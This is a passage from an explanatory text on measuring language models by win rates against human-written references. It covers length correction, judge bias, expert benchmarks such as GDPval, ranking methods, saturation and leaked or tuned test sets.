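If the texts already exist, an evaluator can correct for length statistically. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, developed the best-known method for AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 Turbo as the opponent. They estimate what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. Their formula predicts the judge's verdict from three terms:

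```
log-odds of a win = system + length + instruction

length = φ × tanh(length difference / standard deviation
                  of the length differences)
```

The system term is the candidate's general advantage. The instruction term accounts for some tasks being easier than others for the opponent. The number *φ* measures how strongly the judge's verdicts depend on length for this system, and the tanh function flattens the effect, so the thousandth extra word counts for less than the tenth. After fitting the formula to the verdicts, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate.

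Suppose the system term is 0.2, *φ* is 0.8, and the candidate's answer is longer by one standard deviation. If we ignore the instruction term, the log-odds of winning are 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.81, a 69% chance. Without the length term, the log-odds are 0.2, a 55% chance.

The correction worked well on AlpacaEval. Before the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% when it was told to be concise to 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible. After the correction, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation between AlpacaEval's and Chatbot Arena's rankings rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

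A developer could also exploit the formula by shortening a model's weak answers, so that the formula would attribute the losses to length and cancel them. To prevent this, the researchers added a mild penalty on large values of *φ*, which makes the formula attribute such losses to the model first.

If the candidate is longer than the human reference on nearly every task, the data contain almost no pairs of equal length, and the length-corrected win rate is an extrapolation. A more basic problem is that every candidate is machine-written, so a bonus for machine style raises the system term on every task, exactly as higher quality would, and controlling for length does not remove it. Length control can also hide a real difference in quality, since a longer summary may be better because it includes a fact that the shorter one lacks.

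### Can the judge recognize quality at all?

A judge without bias toward machine text may still be unable to tell which text is better. Baig, Joren and Benton tested this in *TASTE* with 92 pairs of research proposals on AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals, so authorship could not influence the verdicts. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark includes only pairs on which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

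The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as that researcher 60% of the time, averaged over both orders. No other model did clearly better than chance. The estimate for experts is 77%, based on comparing each label with scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who set the label.

This was a very hard test, and the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion and without selecting for confidence. With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a standard error of about five points. But the models' mistakes were partly systematic. They often focused on how well a proposal answered the question that had inspired it, even though Baig and colleagues had told them not to. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

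Weak judgment pulls a win rate toward 50%. If a judge is right with probability *a* whichever text is better, and the candidate really is better on a share *s* of the tasks, then:

```
measured win rate = 50% + (2a − 1) × (s − 50%)
```

If a judge is 60% accurate, a system that is better than the human writer on 80% of tasks will have a measured win rate of only 56%. If the judge is 77% accurate, the measured win rate will be 66%. When the judge can't tell which text is better, even a small bias toward machine style can decide most of the verdicts.

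The problem is unlikely to be as severe for summaries, which a judge can check against the source, but it may be as severe for stories. On the human-written stories, Llama's scores correlated with people's at only 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

### Reducing the bias

Matching length and format takes little effort and removes two known causes of bias. An evaluator can give each system the same word limit as the human writers, check the counts with a program, and strip headings and bullet points from both texts. But if users would benefit from the formatting, stripping it changes what the win rate measures.

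A stronger measure is to rewrite both texts in a neutral style, but there is little evidence that this works. In the study of research plans, ChatGPT corrected the spelling and grammar of the human plans with minimal changes, and the gap of almost a point remained. A full rewrite might do more, but it could also remove the prose that made a human text good, so that the judge would mostly be comparing content. The evaluator could have both the original and the rewritten pairs judged and report both win rates. A large drop after rewriting would show that wording had decided many verdicts, but not whether that wording was better or only more machine-like.

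Using several judges removes only the biases they don't share. For example, averaging a judge that favors long texts with one that favors short texts reduces length bias. But each of the nine judges rarely chose the human summary, and models from rival companies gave the same machine-written research plans high marks. Averaging judges like these would make the win rate more precise without removing the bias they share.

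That leaves human verdicts, which can correct the win rate as well as reveal the bias. Cai and colleagues point to several methods that combine many automatic verdicts with a few human ones. The simplest version takes the judge's win rate on all the pairs and adds the average difference between people and the judge on a random sample:

```
corrected win rate = judge's rate on all pairs
                     + (people's rate − judge's rate) on the sample
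```

Suppose the judge gives the candidate a 72% win rate on 2,000 pairs. On a random 200 of those pairs, the judge gives it 73% and people give it 60%. Subtracting that 13-point difference from 72% gives a corrected win rate of 59%.

This correction removes the judge's bias on average, whatever its cause, but it may add little precision. The 200 human verdicts alone give 60% with a standard error of 3.5 points. If the judge and people disagree on 25% of the sample, the corrected figure has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the 2,000 automatic verdicts add almost nothing. If they disagree on 15%, the standard error falls to about 2.7 points.

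*DIAL*, a method by Cai and colleagues, estimates and removes each judge's position bias, identifies what the judges have in common, and then uses human comparisons to adjust this consensus. The researchers tested it with 21 judges and over 410,000 judgments on three collections with human preferences. Its ranking of 20 models on Chatbot Arena agreed well with people's even when it had few human comparisons. A standard model fitted to the human comparisons alone needed 800 of them before it always gave a usable answer.

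The saving comes from a strong assumption. In its simplest form, *DIAL* assumes that the differences in strength between models, as rated by people, equal the judges' differences multiplied by one number. The human verdicts have to determine only that number, whereas ranking 20 models from human verdicts alone means estimating 19 differences. This is a problem for human references. If human writers were one of the competitors and every judge rated them too low, multiplying all the differences by the same number could not move the writers past a model that the judges had wrongly placed above them.

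A second form of the method lets the human comparisons change the consensus, and sets each source's weight by how well the result predicts human verdicts it has not used. Given enough human verdicts on pairs that include the human texts, it could in principle correct a bias that all the judges share. Nobody has yet shown that it can, because the tests ranked only language models. The tests also showed that a single adjustment for everyone could fail for particular subgroups.

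The simple correction is therefore the safer choice for a win rate against human references. It needs a new random sample for each system, because a judge may overrate one system's style by 13 points and another's by only 3.

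## Does beating the references mean matching people?

A system can beat the references without matching people. A 50% win rate means the judge finds the system's texts about as good as those particular references. The people who wrote the references may be able to write better ones, and their jobs may involve much more than producing such texts.

Suppose a system wins half its comparisons with summaries written by a swimming pool employee. If the employee spent thirty seconds on each summary, the system has only matched rushed work, and the same person might easily beat it given ten minutes. The employee's job also includes work that no summary shows, such as noticing that the Sunday lessons clash with a swimming gala and phoning the parents.

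The same 50% can therefore lead to three different claims, which need increasing amounts of evidence.

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Parity with the texts: the system's texts are as good as these references | A fair judge and enough tasks |
| Parity with the writers: the system writes as well as the people who wrote the references | Also, references that show what the writers can do, from enough different writers |
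| Parity at the job: the system could do the writers' work | Also, tasks that cover the job, output that holds up in use, and serious failures no more often than people have them |

Even parity with the texts is uncertain when a language model is the judge, because such judges often favor machine prose.

### When the references are weak

In 2023, wins over human references led some researchers to declare the field of summarization nearly finished. *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (Pu, Gao and Wan, 2023) compared human summaries with those of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on five tasks. Each task had 50 source texts, all more recent than the models' training data. Two graduate students per task, paid $10 an hour, compared every pair of summaries and preferred the models' summaries to the human ones on all five tasks.

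The researchers then had people count the summary sentences that contradicted the source or added something not in it. The last row gives the share of the human errors that were additions.

| | Single news article | Several articles | English news, Chinese summary | Dialogue | Computer code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors, GPT-4 | 8 | 5 | 16 | 5 | 9 |
| Errors, human | 13 | 62 | 15 | 15 | 46 |
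| Human errors that were additions | 62% | 73% | 33% | 53% | 89% |

The human summaries contained 151 errors and GPT-4's contained 43, but 108 of the human errors, most of them additions, came from two tasks. Going by the percentages, the human summaries of code contradicted the source about five times and GPT-4's about six.

Adding information that isn't in the source text is a fault in a summary, but the information may still be true. A programmer who describes a function may know what it is for, and a journalist may have read other reports. These additions are weak evidence about how well the same people would summarize a text if asked to use only that text.

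The references had other problems too. The news references came from the same kind of source as the weak ones in the study by Stiennon and colleagues. The Chinese references were only partly written by people, because the researchers ran the English references through Google Translate and a linguistics student corrected the result.

Pu and colleagues concluded that most conventional research on summarization methods was no longer necessary and that the field needed better references written by experts. The second conclusion has held up better. In the 2026 paper whose title is a reply to theirs, far stronger models lost most of their comparisons with a different set of human references.

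### A human translation in eighth place, or second

Some "human" references begin as machine output. WMT (2026), the yearly machine-translation conference, told entrants in one of its tasks that any references would be machine translations that people had corrected or a program had selected. A system that beats a corrected machine translation has not necessarily matched people, because the person who corrected it might have written a better translation from scratch.

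*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) analyzes human ratings from the same year's translation test. The raters marked errors and scored each translation from 0 to 100 instead of comparing pairs, but the results show how fragile a claim of parity can be. Translations that people had written from scratch ranked first among 44 systems. Corrected machine translations ranked eighth when every segment counted equally, and second when the researchers first averaged scores within each document.

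The two rankings differ because of speech. Each transcript of a spoken video was a single segment, while a software document could have as many as 37. In the sample the researchers examined, speech made up 66% of documents but only 20% of segments. Averaging by document therefore gives speech much more weight.

People scored much higher than machines on speech, but only slightly higher on everything else. On segments that both translated, the human correctors averaged 83.4 on speech, and the machine-made references that Kanojia and colleagues built averaged 63.9. On everything else, the averages were 79.7 and 77.5. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest entrants, scored lower on documents that came with video or screenshots (74.7) than on plain text (88.6).

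Six machine systems beat the human correctors on one average, but none did on the other. Clients who need subtitles translated should draw the opposite conclusion from clients who need software menus translated. Human translations existed for only six of the 16 language pairs, so the overall ranking partly compares scores from different texts.

### What sets the human bar

A reference also depends on the writer's skill, time, instructions and pay. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, were unusually open about these conditions. They recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, mostly doctoral students, to each write one research proposal on new ways of prompting language models, following a fixed template. Each writer received $300, and the five with the best ideas received another $1,000.

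The writers had ten days and spent an average of 5.5 hours. In a survey afterward, 37 of the 49 said they had come up with their idea on the spot. On average, the writers placed their idea in the top 43% of those they had worked on before. Si and colleagues infer that the study probably collected the writers' median ideas instead of their best ones.

A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, of which about 200 were distinct, and then ranked them to find the best. A person's ordinary idea was therefore compared with the highest-ranked of about 200 machine ideas.

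The 79 expert reviewers didn't know which ideas came from people and which from the machine, and a language model had rewritten all the proposals in one style. On a scale of 1 to 10, they gave the machine ideas 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84. The overall scores, 4.85 for the machine ideas and 4.68 for the human ones, were too close to distinguish. This is a fair comparison with ideas that people produce in ten days for $300, but it can't show that the system has more original ideas than researchers do when they choose what to spend a year on.

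An evaluator can measure how strong the references are by having a new group of writers do the same tasks, with more time or better pay, and having the judge compare their texts with the references. If careful professionals win 75% of these comparisons, a system that wins 55% has beaten the references but is still well short of the professionals. Without such a group, the evaluator should at least publish who wrote the references, how long they took, what they were told, what they earned and whether they used a language model.

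### GDPval and its expert judges

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark sets a much higher standard than most tests. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations with high total pay and mostly digital work, including software developers, film editors and social workers. These occupations come from nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product.

People with at least four years in their occupation, and 14 on average, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually with some files, and the deliverable that the professional produced, such as a spreadsheet, slide deck, legal document or video. Reviewers checked every task at least three times. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, the paper gives the average working time as seven hours in one place and 9.5 hours in another. Half of those tasks took five hours or less.

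Other experts in the same occupation judged the work on the 220 public tasks. They saw the request, the files and the unlabeled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model tried every task three times and three experts judged each attempt, which gives 1,980 comparisons per model but only 220 independent tasks. The experts could sometimes guess which deliverable came from a model, because OpenAI's models used many em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

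The table shows the share of comparisons in which the expert preferred the model's work or called a tie.

| Model | Published | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2025 | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 74.1% |

The GPT-5 figure comes from the news site CoinGeek, and the GPT-5.2 figures from Aigazine.

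Reports often confuse the win rate with the combined rate of wins and ties. The public leaderboard gives both figures, according to the research group Epoch AI. Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, calls the 70.9% a win rate, although it includes ties. Even the original paper lists a "win rate" of 39.0% for GPT-5 and defines the term as how often experts rated the model's work better. Wins alone can't exceed wins and ties together, so the 39.0% probably includes ties.

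An even match scores above 50% when ties count in full, so Claude Opus 4.1, at 47.6%, was more than 2.4 points short of parity. GPT-5.2 Thinking's 70.9% would be an even match only if about 42% of the comparisons were ties. If there were fewer ties, experts preferred its work to the professionals' more often than the reverse.

GPT-5.2 is now a year old, and newer models would probably score higher. Evaluators also use GDPval tasks without comparing the results to human work. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra needed 24 turns per task and Claude Fable 5.1 needed 60. Turn counts measure how efficiently the models work, not whether a professional would have done better.

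### Looks, file formats and the automated grader

Presentation had a large effect on the verdicts. In the 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4.1 did best on every file type except plain text, where GPT-5 led. Experts praised Claude's layout and GPT-5's accuracy. The file types also came from different occupations, so subject matter may explain part of the gap.

Black squares appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDF files, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. The researchers wrote a longer prompt that told it to convert its files to images and inspect them. The squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors fell to 64%, and the win rate rose by five percentage points. The gain is real, since clients do care about broken slides, but GPT-5 knew no more about law or nursing than before, so the win rate is not a measure of professional knowledge.

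Win rates also varied widely between kinds of work. The best models came close to parity in government, retail and wholesale trade, and did much worse in some other sectors. Their win rates were highest on tasks that take a professional less than two hours and fell steadily as tasks became longer.

Because expert judging is expensive, OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. Its agreement with the experts was 65.7%, compared with 70.8% between two experts. A disagreement between a tie and a win counts as half an agreement, so a grader that answered "tie" every time would score at least 50%, which makes the gap more significant than it looks.

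Agreement was highest on the weakest models, partly because graders agree more often by chance when one side wins most comparisons. GPT-4o won only about 12.5% of its comparisons. Two graders who ignored the work and each picked the human's at random 87.5% of the time would agree on 78% of comparisons. The grader agreed less with experts on strong OpenAI models, which OpenAI most needs to measure. It also could not reliably handle 12 of the 220 tasks, such as those requiring internet access. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend using human experts for grading.

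### From the deliverable to the job

The same researchers say that GDPval covers only part of a job. It leaves out manual work and tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, private data, specialized software or talking to other people. Each request is complete, and the model gets one try. Experts rated 89% of the public tasks as well specified, but in most offices someone first has to work out what the client wants.

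To test how much this matters, the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their length, removing hints such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. No professional attempted the shortened requests, so the test can't show how much less a person's work would have worsened.

The choice of occupations is also disputed. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, call it a mistake to select tasks by share of GDP, because they expect the most valuable uses of AI to be concentrated in a few fields. Their benchmark covers chip design, cybersecurity, quantitative trading and similar work, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% in November 2026. The tasks and scoring differ, so that figure doesn't contradict GPT-5.2's 74%, but whether a model matches professionals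 depends on which ones it is compared with.

Even a real win does not save all the time that the professional would have spent, because someone has to check the work. For the public tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues put a professional's average time at 404 minutes and the time to review a model's deliverable at 109 minutes. They imagine a professional who lets the model try once and redoes the task if the result is not good enough. With *w* as the model's win rate and *m* as its working time in minutes:

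```
expected time = m + 109 + (1 − w) × 404
```

GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes per task, which is 90 times as fast as a person. But with a win rate *w* of 39%, the expected time is 360 minutes, so the professional finishes only 1.12 times as fast as without the model. The method saves time only if the win rate is above about 28%, and with GPT-4o it wasted time. At GPT-5.2 Thinking's win rate of 70.9%, with the same review and working times, the professional would be about 1.75 times as fast.

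The formula counts every losing deliverable as useless, although some are still usable. It also assumes that the reviewer catches every bad deliverable, which is too optimistic, and leaves out the time that a company spends checking its own employees' work.

Newsroom America summarizes OpenAI research from December 2026 that links benchmark gains to faster growth in business use. This is some evidence that the scores track something customers value. But companies can use a model more without replacing anyone, so the growth doesn't establish that models match people at the job.

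### How often, but not how badly

A win rate measures how often one text is better, but not by how much. Suppose two systems each win 60 of 100 comparisons by a small margin. The first loses the remaining 40 because its reports are slightly dull. The second loses 38 for the same reason and two because it recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. Both have a win rate of 60%, but the second would be less safe to use in a hospital.

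GDPval is one of the few tests with an analysis of the losses. New experts rated how bad the failures were in a set of GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to professionals' work. They rated about 29% as bad or worse, including about 3% as catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. In another 23% of the ratings, the new expert, unlike the first, preferred the model's work. They rated the rest, a little under half, as acceptable but weaker than the human version.

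GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons. If the rated losses are typical, about 18% of all its deliverables were unfit for use and a little under 2% were catastrophic. If one catastrophic error costs a company $50,000, these errors cost about $900 per task on average, while the average public task is worth about $400 in a professional's wages.

Nobody rated the professionals' losing deliverables in the same way, so it is unknown whether people make catastrophic errors less often than the model does. The model's winning deliverables weren't rated this way either, and an expert might prefer a good-looking report without noticing a dangerously wrong number in it.

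To compare serious failures, an evaluator can have experts rate every deliverable, human and machine, as usable, unusable or dangerous, separately from judging which is better. Measuring rare failures takes many tasks. If a system has no dangerous failures in 220 tasks, its true rate could still be as high as about 1.4% at the usual 95% confidence level.

### When people carried out the winning ideas

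A judge can also prefer work that turns out badly. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from their earlier idea study. Each researcher was randomly assigned an idea within their preferred topics and did not know whether a person or a machine had written it. People had written 19 of the ideas and the machine 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper.

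They could change details such as the dataset, but not the central method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the finished projects, also without knowing where the ideas came from. The table compares each idea's scores before and after the work, on a scale of 1 to 10.

| | Human, before | Human, after | Machine, before | Machine, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
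| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The machine ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before anyone tried them, and lower on all four afterward. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas. But with only 43 projects, the final differences were not statistically significant, so we can't tell whether the human ideas were really better.

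The change seems to come mostly from what reviewers could see. They often assumed that a proposed method would work, but when they read a finished project, they could see that it barely beat a simple alternative, cost too much to run or lacked an important comparison.

Some machine proposals were also too expensive to carry out as written. Six planned studies with human raters, such as native speakers of several languages, and the researchers replaced these with automatic scoring. Leaving out those six ideas did not change the main result. Careless work on the machine ideas is also unlikely to explain the result, since reviewers found the two groups of projects almost equally faithful to the original ideas.

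The experiment covers one narrow kind of research and a model from 2024. In win-rate comparisons too, a judge who sees only a text has to guess how it will perform. For some work, an evaluator can check by running code, waiting to see whether a forecast comes true, or asking a reader to answer questions about a document from its summary alone, a test that Pu and colleagues also recommend. If the winning texts do no better on such tests than the losing ones, the win rate measures how convincing the writing is.

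Machine-generated ideas can succeed when experimental results guide the search. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* describes a system that tests its own ideas in experiments and learns from the results. Within ten rounds, it found ways of training language models that were substantially better than standard methods. But the paper compares them with those methods, not with what researchers would have found with the same computing budget.

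A model that beats the references may still have a narrower range of ideas than people do. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) finds that models' ideas cluster around certain patterns, while the ideas in human papers are more varied. A win rate doesn't measure this range, because the judge sees only one pair at a time. A system that gave every laboratory the same good idea, so that they all ran the same experiment, could win more than half of its comparisons.

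## Can systems be ranked by their win rates against the same references?

Win rates against the same references usually rank systems correctly when the systems differ widely in quality and none of them wins or loses nearly every comparison. They are less reliable for systems of similar quality, and they hardly separate systems that beat the references almost every time.

Ranking systems by their win rates against the same references assumes that if system A beats the references more often than system B does, A would also beat B in a direct comparison. This can be false even if every verdict is right. In this invented example, a perfectly consistent judge ranks three texts on each of 100 tasks.

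| Tasks | Best text | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | B | A | reference |
| 20 | A | reference | B |
| 40 | reference | B | A |

A beats the references on 60 tasks and B on only 40, yet B's text is better than A's on 80 tasks. Both systems beat the reference on 40 of those 80 tasks and lose to it on the other 40, so their win rates don't reflect B's advantage.

The assumption also fails when a judge's preferences on a single task form a cycle. Given the reference summary of the pool notice and two others, A and B, a judge might prefer A to the reference because A gives the reopening time, the reference to B because the reference reads better, and B to A because B is shorter. The order of any two summaries then depends on whether the judge compares them directly or compares each with the third.

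### Changing the opponent

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested how much the choice of opponent matters. They had GPT-4 Turbo compare 20 models' answers to the AlpacaEval questions, judging every pair of models in both orders with two calls per order. The opponents were all models, so the results are only indirect evidence about human references.

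The researchers also looked for contradictory preferences on single questions, using four groups of three models and adding GPT-3.5 Turbo as a second judge. GPT-4 Turbo contradicted itself on 4.0 to 8.5% of the questions, most often when the three models were close in quality. GPT-3.5 Turbo contradicted itself on 21 to 23%, not much below the 25% that random choices would produce.

Position bias caused many of these contradictions. For GPT-4 Turbo, averaging both orders instead of picking one at random reduced them by 17 to 44%. Some remained even on questions where every preference stayed the same when the order was swapped, but Zarei and colleagues found cycles in at most 1.7% of groups of summaries with such stable preferences. Allowing the judge to declare ties made contradictions more common.

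When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts over all the questions, no three models formed a cycle, but the win rates still didn't fit a single scale. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons with each other. On a single scale, they would have done equally well against Claude 3 Opus, but GPT-4 Turbo beat it 72% of the time and GPT-4o 68%. An evaluator who used Claude as the only opponent would have reported a four-point lead for GPT-4 Turbo that doesn't appear in the direct comparison.

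The researchers then used each of the 20 models in turn as the fixed opponent, which gave 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models had the same place in all of them. On average, two rankings put 61% of the models in the same place. Exact agreement is a strict test, because a swap between neighbors changes two places, and neighbors are often close enough to swap by chance. Still, a model's exact place means little unless the reader knows which opponent was used.

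### Comparing every system with every other

Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every system with every other in a round robin, then using the Bradley-Terry model to find the strengths that best fit all the results. If A beats B with odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C with odds of 3 to 1, the model predicts that A will beat C with odds of 6 to 1. When all systems are compared only with the references, the model ranks them exactly as their win rates do.

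The round robin brought the ranking slightly closer to the one from people's votes on Chatbot Arena. With the correction for length, the Spearman correlation rose from 95.0% to 96.4% and the Kendall correlation from 82.1% to 86.3%. The Kendall figures mean that, of the 190 pairs of models, the fixed opponent put 17 in the wrong order and the round robin 13. Correcting for length had a larger effect, reducing the number of wrongly ordered pairs with the fixed opponent from 35 to 17, so it is the better choice for an evaluator who can make only one of the two improvements.

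A round robin of 20 systems takes 190 pairings, instead of the 20 needed to compare each system with the same references. To reduce that number, Xu and colleagues place each new system with something like a binary search, comparing it with a system near the middle of the ranking, then with a stronger or weaker one depending on the result. On a leaderboard of 20, a new system needs about five opponents, and the ranking is almost as good as the full round robin's. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues similarly use a sorting algorithm to decide which systems to compare, and a separate rule to choose the prompts.

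### Why a middling opponent works best

The strongest and weakest opponents give the worst rankings. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) had five judges compare every pair of 22 models on 750 prompts, for a total of about 866,000 judgments. They then ranked the models using each one in turn as the only opponent, and checked how closely each ranking matched the one from all the pairs.

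With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, using the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B as the reference put about 5 of the 231 pairs of models in the wrong order. Using the strongest model, o3, misordered 21 pairs, and using the weak Llama 4 Maverick misordered 20. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so comparisons with it on those prompts revealed little about which of the other models was better.

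The choice of opponent mattered at least as much as the choice of judge. Replacing the best opponent with the worst lowered the correlation with people's votes by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. The best and worst judges differed by 0.18.

Human references are an opponent of middling strength only while some systems beat them and others don't. A judge that favors machine-like prose raises every system's win rate, which leaves less room between the top systems and 100%.

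A small pilot can reveal the problem before the evaluator runs the full test. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how often two systems received different verdicts against the same opponent. Estimates from ten prompts and at least three systems correlated above 0.86 with the results from the full set and reliably identified the worst opponents.

### Near 0% and 100%

Win rates become less informative near the ends of the scale, a problem called *saturation*. The Elo scale, which expresses Bradley-Terry strengths in points, makes it easy to calculate. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), which rates chatbots from about 1.8 million comparisons, gives the usual formula for the stronger side's expected score, with ties as half a win:

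```
expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400))
```

The table applies it to a system's lead over the references. The last column shows how precisely 200 tasks would measure that lead if each task gave one win or loss.

| Lead in Elo points | Expected win rate | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25 points |
| 200 | 76% | 29 |
| 400 | 91% | 43 |
| 600 | 97% | 71 |
| 800 | 99% | 124 |

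The first 200 points of improvement raise the win rate by 26 percentage points, but the last 200 raise it by only two. The same happens in reverse for systems that nearly always lose.

AlpacaEval first compared systems with text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. GPT-4 beat it 95.3% of the time and Claude 88.4%. The seven-point gap understates the difference between them, because the odds of winning are about 20 to 1 for GPT-4 and 7.6 to 1 for Claude. If the Bradley-Terry model held, GPT-4 would beat Claude about 73% of the time.

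In January 2024, AlpacaEval switched to GPT-4 Turbo as the opponent to make the test harder and better reflect the state of the art. It changed the judge at the same time, so the old and new win rates are not comparable.

The change left more room for differences between the strongest models' win rates, but it pushed the weaker models' win rates close together at the low end. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024), which compares models trained on different sets of instructions, gives little weight to the new win rates because the gaps between them were too small to be significant.

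According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), tests that their designers expected to stay hard for years now become saturated within months.

### Replacing the human opponent

One response to saturation is to rate systems against one another instead of against people. OpenAI's GDPval originally compared systems' work with that of professionals. The testing company Artificial Analysis now uses GDPval's 220 public tasks for a version in which a panel of language models compares the systems' work in pairs.

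As of June 2026, Artificial Analysis had set the work of human experts at about 1000 Elo points, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, so a score above 1000 meant that judges preferred the system's work to the experts' more often than not. In *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Artificial Analysis instead fixes the scale by setting a model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, which implies that it would beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash about 82% of the time, but readers can no longer tell from its score how often it would beat a human expert.

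Rating models only against each other also hides mistakes that they all make. If every system forgets to mention that Friday's swimming lessons have moved, none of them loses a comparison because of it. Comparing them with a human-written summary that includes the new day would expose the omission. This matters because systems trained on similar data may well share weaknesses.

A ranking can also include people alongside the systems. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support conversations, assesses people and language models together and rates them with a Bradley-Terry model. People's texts are then compared with those of weak systems as well as strong ones, so people's ratings don't depend only on comparisons they nearly always lose.

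But *HEART* sets the average rating at 1500, so adding a strong model lowers every other rating, including the person's. The gap between the person's rating and a given system's is therefore more useful than either rating alone.

An evaluator can instead commission better references. If systems beat hurried summaries 97% of the time, using summaries by well-paid specialists may lower the win rates enough to reveal differences between systems. This keeps the comparison with people, but it costs more, and the new win rates can't be compared with the old ones. Judging a few systems against both sets would show roughly how much harder the new references are to beat.

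### Leaked references and tuning to the test

References can end up in the training data of the systems they are meant to test. A system that copies a reference almost word for word should roughly tie with it, so copying pulls the win rate toward 50%. This raises the win rate of a weak system but lowers it for a system that would otherwise have written something better than the reference. A strong system gains if it learns what the references contain and improves on them.

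Word-overlap scores such as ROUGE can help detect whether a system has seen the references. If its texts share long phrases with the references but not with other people's texts for the same tasks, it probably has. Overlap can't detect a system that learned the content and changed the wording.

Tasks are safer if they are new, like the recent articles that Zarei and colleagues used, or private. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave private test sets more weight in its overall index "to prevent gaming". By version 5, the index excluded the company's GDPval test, whose tasks are public, and included a private test of office work. But when the references are written by people, each new set of tasks means paying writers again.

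Developers can also tune a system to a test without any leak. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) changed only the target length given to a small Llama model, and the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval ranged from 23% to 29%. This six-point spread is nearly as large as the seven-point improvement typical of published comparisons.

Luck can have a similar effect. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good versions of a system on the same 200 tasks and reports the highest win rate. If each version's win rate has a standard error of 2.9 points and the correlation between versions is 0.5, the reported win rate will be almost four points too high, on average. Repeating the test on the same tasks won't reveal this. The evaluator needs a second set of tasks and references that nobody used to choose the version.

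### When a fixed reference set is worth keeping

If the references and the judge stay the same, researchers can compare a win rate from 2024 with one from 2026 without running the older system again. In a rating system, by contrast, new competitors can change the old systems' scores.

Judges often change. AlpacaEval's software added GPT-4.1 as an optional judge in August 2025, but Klu's online glossary entry *What is AlpacaEval?* warns that GPT-4.1's results aren't comparable with the published leaderboard, which was last updated in December 2024. Human judges also change, and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues that people's standards for language models have risen. Evaluators should therefore save every system's texts so that a new judge can compare them with the references.

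The other advantage is that ranking takes fewer comparisons, because each new system is compared only with the references. This saves nothing for three systems or fewer, since three systems form only three pairs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore recommend comparing them directly when the aim is to rank them.

For a larger group, an evaluator can combine the two methods. With 20 systems and 100 tasks, comparing every system with the references takes 4,000 calls, and comparing each system directly with the next one in the resulting ranking adds 3,800. The total is about a fifth of the calls in a full round robin. If a lower-ranked system clearly beats the one above it, the evaluator should run more comparisons before publishing that part of the ranking.
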